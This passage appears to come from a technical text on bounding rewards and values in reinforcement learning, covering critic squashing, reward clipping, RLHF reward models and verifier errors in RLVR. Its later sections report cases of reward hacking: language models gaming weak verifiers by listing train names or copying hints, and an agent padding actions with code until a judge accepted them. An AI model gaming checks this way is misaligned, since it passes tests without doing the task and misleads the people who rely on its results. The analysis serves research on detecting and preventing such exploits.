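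Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, demonstrate the problem in language-model training. Their model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that it will turn out correct. They replace the critic's raw output z with

V = r_min + (r_max − r_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

which always lies between r_min and r_max.

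The first test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, so a sound training method should reach almost full reward. It used a setting in which errors in the critic strongly affect the policy. With a linear output, the critic predicted values outside the range 0 to 1, and training was unstable. With the limited output, the reward rose towards 1. In a larger test on about 40,300 problems, removing the limit from a method that worked well slowed learning and lowered the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

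The limit does not make an estimate accurate, since a critic can still output 0.9 when the true value is 0.1. It can also slow learning near the ends of the interval, where small changes in the prediction require large changes in z. On a scale from 0 to 1, z must be about 32 to predict 0.99 and about 318 to predict 0.999.

Clipping a network's output when it is above the limit can also block learning, because small changes to the network don't affect the clipped value and training gets no signal to correct it. For this reason, *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* clips values only when it calculates training targets for the critic, not when it uses the critic to improve the policy.

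Bolychev and colleagues use a limit on the critic's value estimates in a proof. Their agent starts with a working controller and gradually replaces it with a learned policy. During an episode, the agent accepts a learned action if its estimated value beats the previous record by at least ν. Otherwise it usually uses the controller, but it sometimes accepts the learned action anyway, with a probability that steadily falls during the episode. If the first estimate is 0, estimates can't exceed 100 and ν = 1, the agent can set at most 101 records, counting the first. Without a limit on the estimates, it could keep setting records forever. Because the records run out and the other acceptances become less likely, the controller eventually takes over for good. In an episode of unlimited length, the agent therefore reaches its goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the controller alone.

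When the designer doesn't know the true range, a cap on values has the same weakness as any other guessed bound. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several agents on recorded data, caps the critic's targets at the largest return in the data, or a multiple of it. If the cap is set at a best recorded return of 60, policies worth 65 and 80 may both appear to be worth 60. The paper points out that the trained policy can still earn more than the cap, but the cap can hide which policy is better. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes the critic's range in advance and rescales the rewards to fit, using the running variance and maximum of the returns.

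The interval must also include any failure penalty. With H\* = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected penalty is 1.76 per step, so the failure state has a value of −176. A network limited to values between 0 and 100 would output at least 0 for that state, which removes the effect of the penalty.

### Weighted norms for growing rewards

The contraction proof for the Bellman operator measures the distance between two value functions by their largest difference in any state. When values grow without limit, that distance can be infinite. The usual solution is to divide by a weight w(s) ≥ 1 that grows along with the values:

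‖V‖_w = the largest value of |V(s)|/w(s) over all states

Two conditions replace bounded rewards. For some numbers R and κ, every state and action must satisfy

|r(s, a)| ≤ R w(s)

average of w(s′) over next states ≤ κ w(s), with γκ < 1

The second is called a drift condition. It lets the weight grow on average, but more slowly than discounting shrinks it.

To see why this is enough, take two guesses V and W. The rewards cancel as before, so the updated guesses differ in state s by at most γ times the average of |V(s′) − W(s′)|. This is at most γ‖V − W‖_w times the average of w(s′), and so at most γκ‖V − W‖_w w(s). Dividing by w(s) gives

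‖TV − TW‖_w ≤ γκ‖V − W‖_w

The operator is again a contraction, with γκ in place of γ, and every value satisfies |V(s)| ≤ R w(s)/(1 − γκ). For the reward that grows by 0.5% per step, we can use the reward itself as the weight. Then R = 1 and κ = 1.005, so the bound is 198 times the current reward, which is exactly the return.

Quadratic costs need a different weight. Suppose a cart is s metres from its target and pays s² on every step. Its controller reduces the distance by a tenth each step, and random disturbances with variance 1 push it around. With w(s) = 1 + 0.005s², the average next weight is

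1 + 0.005(0.81s² + 1) = 1.005 + 0.00405s²

which is at most 1.005 w(s), so κ = 1.005. The cost is at most 200 w(s), so the discounted cost is at most

200 × 198 × (1 + 0.005s²) ≈ 39,600 + 198s²

The exact discounted cost is about 500 + 5.05s², so the bound is finite but loose. It is loose because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together, since the weight grows fastest at the target, while the cost is largest relative to the weight far from it. Even so, the bound implies that a lump-sum penalty above 39,600 + 198s² for a crash at distance s is always enough to stop the cart from crashing on purpose, if the cart incurs no cost afterwards.

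Weighted norms also let us compare a simulator with reality. If the simulated controller reduces the distance by 9% per step instead of 10%, the two discounted costs differ by about 50 + 0.5s². This difference grows without limit as s grows, but its weighted norm is about 100. Bozkurt and colleagues prove weighted-norm bounds on the loss from using a policy designed for the wrong model. In the warehouse example, where costs are bounded, their weighted bound is also much tighter than the unweighted one at the usual stock levels.

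The drift condition is still a strong assumption about the dynamics. If the cart's distance instead grew by 10% per step, its square would grow by 21%, and the discounted cost would be infinite. Requiring the condition for every action also rules out many control problems, because the cost can grow without limit as actions get larger. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require it only for a few policies, including the best policy in each model. This is enough to compare the two models, but it guarantees nothing about an agent that tries other actions while it learns.

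Queues satisfy the condition more easily. If at most one customer arrives per step, the weight 1.005^i for a queue of length i grows by at most 0.5% per step. Any polynomial cost eventually grows more slowly than this weight, so it satisfies the condition on rewards. *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026) uses a similar argument to allow any polynomial holding cost.

Toda relaxes the drift condition by requiring it only on average over the long run. At γ = 0.95, the ordinary condition limits the expected growth of savings to about 5% a year in every state of the economy, which is less than stocks often earn. Suppose savings alternate between growing by 10% one year and not growing the next. The good years violate the ordinary condition, because 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. Over two years, the factor is 0.95² × 1.10 = 0.993, so the operator is a contraction over the whole cycle.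 Toda also shows that the relaxed condition is almost necessary. In a version of the problem without other income, the best possible value is infinite if average growth more than offsets discounting.

### Limits on moments instead of ranges

For noisy rewards, the usual replacement for a range is a limit on how spread out the noise is. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) assumes that for some ε between 0 and 1,

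average of |reward − mean reward|^(1+ε) ≤ v

At ε = 1, this bounds the variance. Smaller values of ε allow heavier-tailed distributions, whose variance may be infinite.

The paper studies bandits, which are repeated one-step decisions. It measures regret, the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Over T decisions, the worst-case regret grows as T to the power 1/(1 + ε). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

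| ε | Regret grows as | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | T^0.67 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | T^0.91 | 285,000 |

As ε approaches 0, the regret becomes almost proportional to T, so the agent hardly improves. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026), guarantees for tasks with many steps can depend on the number of episodes in the same way.

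Some standard results need only finite reward variance. Q-learning, which updates its estimate of Q after each observed step, converges to the optimal values under certain conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists bounded rewards as one of those conditions, but its proof uses them only to bound the variance of the noise. Rewards with bounded means and bounded variance would therefore be enough.

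With discounting, a limit on the spread of each reward also limits the spread of the return. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1, each reward has a standard deviation of at most 1.12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return's standard deviation is at most 112, even if rewards on different steps are strongly correlated.

A limit on the variance also gives confidence intervals, but the ordinary average may then need a very large number of runs to reach high confidence. Suppose the standard deviation of the return is at most 50, and the engineer wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that the estimate is off by more than 1. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, requires 2.5 billion runs. Median-of-means estimation divides the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so a few extreme runs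 can't dominate the result. A standard version of its guarantee requires about 1.1 million runs. If the engineer also knows that returns lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 73,000 runs for the ordinary average.

The limit on the variance, like a range, has to come from outside the data. An engineer who assumes such a limit may also be assuming, without noticing, that the policy is almost perfectly safe. For example, if a catastrophe lowers the return by 1,000,000, the standard deviation can be at most 50 only if the chance of a catastrophe is below about 2.5 in a billion per run.

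## Does clipping or squashing a reward make training safer?

If a reward has no useful limits, an engineer can impose some by transforming each reward before the agent learns from it. The transformed reward then satisfies the assumption behind the earlier bounds. But the agent maximises the transformed reward, and the best policy for that may differ from the best policy for the original. The examples use γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

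### Three ways to bound a reward

Hard clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen interval with the nearest endpoint. With limits of −1 and 1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of 0.3 stays the same.

Min-max scaling replaces r with (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), which lies between 0 and 1. If the engineer doesn't know the limits, the algorithm uses the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, so the scaling changes whenever a reward falls outside that range.

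Sigmoid squashing replaces r with

σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r))

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−r)) is steepest at r = 0, where it equals 0.5, and flattens towards 0 for large negative rewards and towards 1 for large positive ones. It turns a reward of 4 into 0.982 and a reward of 10 into 0.99995.

With fixed limits, none of these methods makes a smaller reward exceed a larger one. But each can reverse the ranking of two policies, because an agent ranks policies by their expected total reward over time.

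Suppose one policy receives rewards of 10 and then 0, while another receives 1 and then 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are 10 and 1.99. Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 changes the returns to 1 and 1.99, so the agent prefers the second policy, which is worse under the original rewards.

Squashing causes a similar reversal when outcomes are random. An even chance of a reward of 10 or 0 is worth 5 on average, more than a sure reward of 4. After squashing, the gamble is worth (0.99995 + 0.5)/2 ≈ 0.75 and the sure reward is worth 0.98.

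That reversal makes the agent more cautious, but below zero the sigmoid curves the other way and encourages gambling. It turns a sure loss of 4 into a reward of 0.018, and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing into an expected reward of 0.25. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although its expected loss is 5 rather than 4. Negative rewards often stand for harm, which is what a designer would least want the agent to gamble with.

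Min-max scaling with fixed limits is a linear change, so it can reverse a ranking only if some episodes end earlier than others. For example, the walking robot with rewards from −2 to 1 did better by falling at once when its best gait earned −0.2 per step. Scaling turns −0.2 into 0.6, so walking forever has a return of 60 and is now better than falling. This reversal helps only because scaling happened to add an alive bonus. When the limits come from past rewards, a reward's scaled value also depends on when it arrives. A reward of 5 scales to 1 if the range so far is 0 to 5, but a later reward of 8 scales to only 0.8 if the range has grown to 0 to 10.

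Clipping can also make a failure penalty too small to deter unsafe behavior. A lump-sum penalty of 12 is just enough to stop the robot from sprinting along the ledge. If the learning algorithm clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty shrinks to 1. Sprinting then has a return of 9.57, compared with 0 for standing still.

### Reward clipping in Atari agents

Reward clipping spread through DQN, a 2015 program that learned a variety of Atari 2600 games with the same algorithm and settings. Its reward was the change in the game's score. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that a point in Pong is worth 1, but a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger changes to the network, so settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another. DQN avoided this by clipping every reward to between −1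 and 1.

After clipping, the ghost was worth no more than any other prize of at least one point, so the agent learned to score often rather than highly. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider this a good rule of thumb for Atari but not for other tasks, and note that clipping sometimes led to very different play. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes the Atari games Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve because the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

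Clipping was meant to keep learning stable, and later methods achieved that without changing the reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed one such method, Pop-Art, in which the network predicts a normalised value n and the algorithm computes the actual value as sn + m. The algorithm updates the mean m and the scale s from recent training targets. Each time they change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the actual values stay the same. For example, if m rises from 0 to 5 and s from 1 to 10, a prediction of n = 3 becomes n = −0.2, and the actual value is still 10 × (−0.2) + 5 = 3.

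Pop-Art also bounds the normalised targets used in training. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, no normalised target can exceed 100 in absolute value. The rewards themselves can be unbounded, and the agent's objective does not change.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows that much of clipping's benefit came from making training more stable. It reports median scores for a single agent trained on 57 Atari games, where 100% is human performance. Without Pop-Art, the agent scored about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped ones. With Pop-Art, it scored 110% with clipping and 101% without.

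Another approach squashes values instead of rewards. The agent in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) learns h(Q) in place of Q, where

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

For each update, the method converts the next state's squashed value back to the original units, adds the reward, and squashes the total. Because it adds before squashing, the policy that receives 10 and then 0 still ranks above the one that receives 1 and then 1. Random outcomes can still cause a reversal because the network learns the average of squashed totals, which is 1.21 for the even chance of 10 and 1.28 for the sure 4. The function h also compresses large values without bounding them. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this method as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari at the time. Agent57, then the leading Atari agent, used it.

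### Why reward-model scores have no natural limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The standard reward model assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

σ(score of A − score of B)

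Only the difference between scores affects this probability. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't fix where the scale begins. They don't fix where it ends either, because when people always prefer A to B, the model can improve its fit by widening the gap between the two scores indefinitely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's final layer as a weighted sum of features, which can produce any number. The paper's alternative uses only non-negative features and weights, so its scores have a lower limit of 0 but still no upper limit.

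A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so some response must have the highest score. But there are far too many possible responses to find that score by checking them all.

### Large rewards close to the original model

To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, engineers usually add the token penalty described in the previous section, with the original model as the reference. Adding up the logarithms in that penalty over each response, then averaging over the new model's responses, gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original.

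*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. For any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

To prove this, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. The new policy scores more than t with that probability, which adds at least about c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

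(c/t) × ln((c/t)/(original probability of a score above t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential distribution, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the cost approaches a fixed amount.

The table compares these two cases for c = 10. The original probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the exponential case. The new policy raises the average score by about 15 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

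| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy gives the same kinds of responses as the original model except one time in a million, when it produces text with an enormous score. If that score is an error, the policy's responses are no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

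The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Heavy-tailed errors can also make selection fail without a KL penalty. Suppose an engineer keeps only responses that score above some threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than true quality does, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the average quality of the kept responses returns to its level before selection.

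### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

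Random samples rarely contain extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce the highest-scoring one they found. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out more dangerous sequences.

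Light tails are not enough to prevent reward hacking, which means getting high measured reward by exploiting flaws in the reward without serving the intended goal. Earlier experiments found that training too hard on a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward model's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses. The paper gives the average quality of these responses as 0 in the limit, but it approaches 1. In either case, demanding higher scores stops improving quality. Bounding the reward to remove heavy tails would not fix this problem.

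Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerates the extremes. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a small language model on these rewards with a KL penalty and judged it with a stronger reward model. The training reward generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed.

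Their remedy leaves the reward unbounded and replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ depends on the strength of the penalty. Under one version of the Rényi penalty, the factor is proportional to r − t for scores above a threshold t and zero below it, so a score of 100 has far less influence. In the experiments, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at the orders they tested. They gave both the same weight, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

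### What a bound on the reward prevents

A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic policies in the theorem. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K limits the share of probability that has moved to √(K/2). Moving that share can change the average of a reward with span L by at most

L√(K/2)

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limit for rewards between 0 and R_max. At a KL divergence of 0.00003, a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 0.004, whereas the heavy-tailed score in the table rose by 15.

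The limit is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches 2, because √(2/2) is 1, the whole range of the reward. Simply generating N responses and returning the one with the highest score can produce a KL divergence as high as ln N − 1 + 1/N, which passes 2 at N = 20. Aminian and colleagues assume bounded rewards, but they still have to address the harm from optimising an inaccurate one. They find that choosing randomly among the N responses, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduces this harm, especially when the reward model is poor.

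The engineer must also squash each reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn against maximising a squashed average, σ(average score), minus a KL penalty. The original heavy-tailed policy in the table has an average score of 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82. The policy in the last row has an average of about 16.5, which squashes to almost exactly 1, with almost no increase in KL divergence. If the engineer instead averages the squashed scores, switching to that policy raises the average by less than one millionth, because only one response in a million has changed. Squashing the average therefore leaves the incentive to produce rare, enormous scores in place. Once the reward term is close to its maximum, reducing the KL divergence improves the objective most.

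Bounding a reward can also introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are occasionally enormous. If its designer clips the reward, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the agent has no reason to distinguish between them.

### The sigmoid method

Fu and colleagues, whose variance bound appeared earlier, compare several ways of transforming the reward in RLHF. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), also generates a reference response to the same prompt from the original model. The reward is

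σ(score of the new response − score of the reference response)

This is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the new response, according to the formula used to train the model. PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses by default, although using one worked about as well.

At the start of training, the two scores are similar, so the reward is near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. When the new response is 4 points ahead, the reward is 0.98 and the slope is about a fourteenth of what it was, so the model gains little from raising its score further. Fu and colleagues designed it this way because, in their experiments, the reward model's estimated preference stopped tracking an outside judge once it passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points.

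The main comparison used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, on about 33,000 examples. The reward model agreed with human preferences on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers a response to the original model's response, and was corrected here for length. MT-Bench rates conversations from 0 to 10.

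| Training reward | Limits on the reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Not applicable | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by running mean and deviation | None | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to a moving range | Limits move | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from five merged reward models | None | 60.7% | 4.73 |
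| Min-max scaling with running limits | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score made the model useless. Some responses were meaningless strings of impressive technical words, and others were long but didn't answer the question. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, one model praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

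Clipping did no better, probably because its limits moved. The algorithm clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the highest possible reward is 1. If the model then learns a trick that raises the mean to 10 and the standard deviation stays the same, the limit rises to 11. The reward is always bounded, but the bound can keep rising. A fixed ceiling worked better. When Fu and colleagues replaced all scores above a chosen value with that value, lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

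Min-max scaling also used moving limits, but its rewards could never exceed 1. It may have helped partly by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the highest score so far jumps from 10 to 100 while the lowest stays at 0, an improvement from 4 to 6 earns 0.02 instead of 0.2. The KL penalty doesn't shrink, so its influence relative to the reward grows tenfold. In a separate test, raising the KL weight tenfold improved the win rate without any reward transformation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a stronger penalty from the effect of bounding the reward.

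Success in the table depends on more than whether the reward is bounded. The merged reward model was unbounded and still beat the original model, while some bounded rewards did badly. A sigmoid without the reference score performed substantially worse than PAR. Another sigmoid was steeper and shifted so that it rose late and then levelled off abruptly. It stayed between 0 and 1 but still led to reward hacking later in training, which suggests that where the curve is steep matters as well as its limits.

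When Fu and colleagues trained on the data a second time, the win rates of min-max scaling and the merged reward model declined, while PAR's stayed high.

PAR's advantage varied with the model and the algorithm. In PPO training on a second dataset, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B eventually collapsed with the raw score but not with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward. PAR had less of an advantage with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and doesn't need a critic. With Llama3.1-8B and GRPO, the raw score's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its reward kept rising. PAR's win rate also fell as its reward rose, but by less, and ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

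Language models made most of these judgements. As a check, two of the researchers rated 200 of PAR's comparisons. One preferred the trained model in 70% of them and the other in 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model found during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, which gives the engineer more time to stop training.

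The paper's variance theorem only weakly explains these results. It requires discounting and assumes that each token's reward, including the unbounded KL term, stays below 1 in absolute value. At the paper's weight of 0.005, the KL term would exceed 1 only if the logarithm of the probability ratio were above 200, so the assumption may often hold. Even then, the theorem only bounds the variance at one million for the paper's discount factor of 0.999.

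### Bounded rewards can still be wrong

Bounding a reward limits how much an exploit can earn, but the exploit may still earn the maximum. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for example, trains language models with an automatic verifier. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the verifier for a programming task runs only a few tests, code that passes them but fails on other inputs earns 1, the same as correct code.

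Clipping or squashing can't fix this, because all passing responses have the same reward, and any transformation of that reward gives them all the same new one.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse when training makes the problem worse. Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%. The average reward increases by half, but correct responses fall from 42% to 36%.

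Whether q rises depends on how updates affect correct and wrong answers. An update that favors correct answers over failing ones may favor accepted wrong answers even more. Wrong answers also contribute to the update in proportion to q, so exploits can reinforce themselves as they become more common. In a simple simulation, training improved correctness when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

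Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those digits, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, exploitative and failing examples. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

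The experiment made the exploit unusually easy to learn, but the same paper proves a more general limit on detecting exploits. A complete record of the prompts, responses, rewards and changes to the model would be the same if every accepted response had been correct, because the verifier would have made the same decisions. Therefore, no method that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect the errors. Someone who reads the responses can detect them by using knowledge of the task that is not in the record.

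In the digit task, the researchers added such information by checking some accepted responses against the true answers. They corrected each update to make the known exploits less likely, but left out the part of the correction that would slow the growth in reward. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

Models that nobody designed to cheat also find exploits. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes a verifier that only checks whether the answer classifies the given trains correctly. The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains and testing the same answer again, because a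 real rule still works after renaming and a list of names fails.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, used this shortcut, while the tested models without RLVR never did. More computation made it more common. GPT-5-mini used it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that RLVR was the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model, one with the weak verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. The shortcut spread only in the copy with the weak verifier, because renaming the trains removed the incentive to use it. A tighter bound on the reward would have left that incentive unchanged.

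A verifier that uses a language model as a judge has further weaknesses. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped this exploit.

Engineers can look for such flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a software-testing technique, to the verifier by feeding it many unusual inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. Any wrong answer the verifier accepts is an exploit that a model could learn if it isn't fixed. One such flaw is treating printed output as proof that code works, since a program can print the expected answer without computing it.
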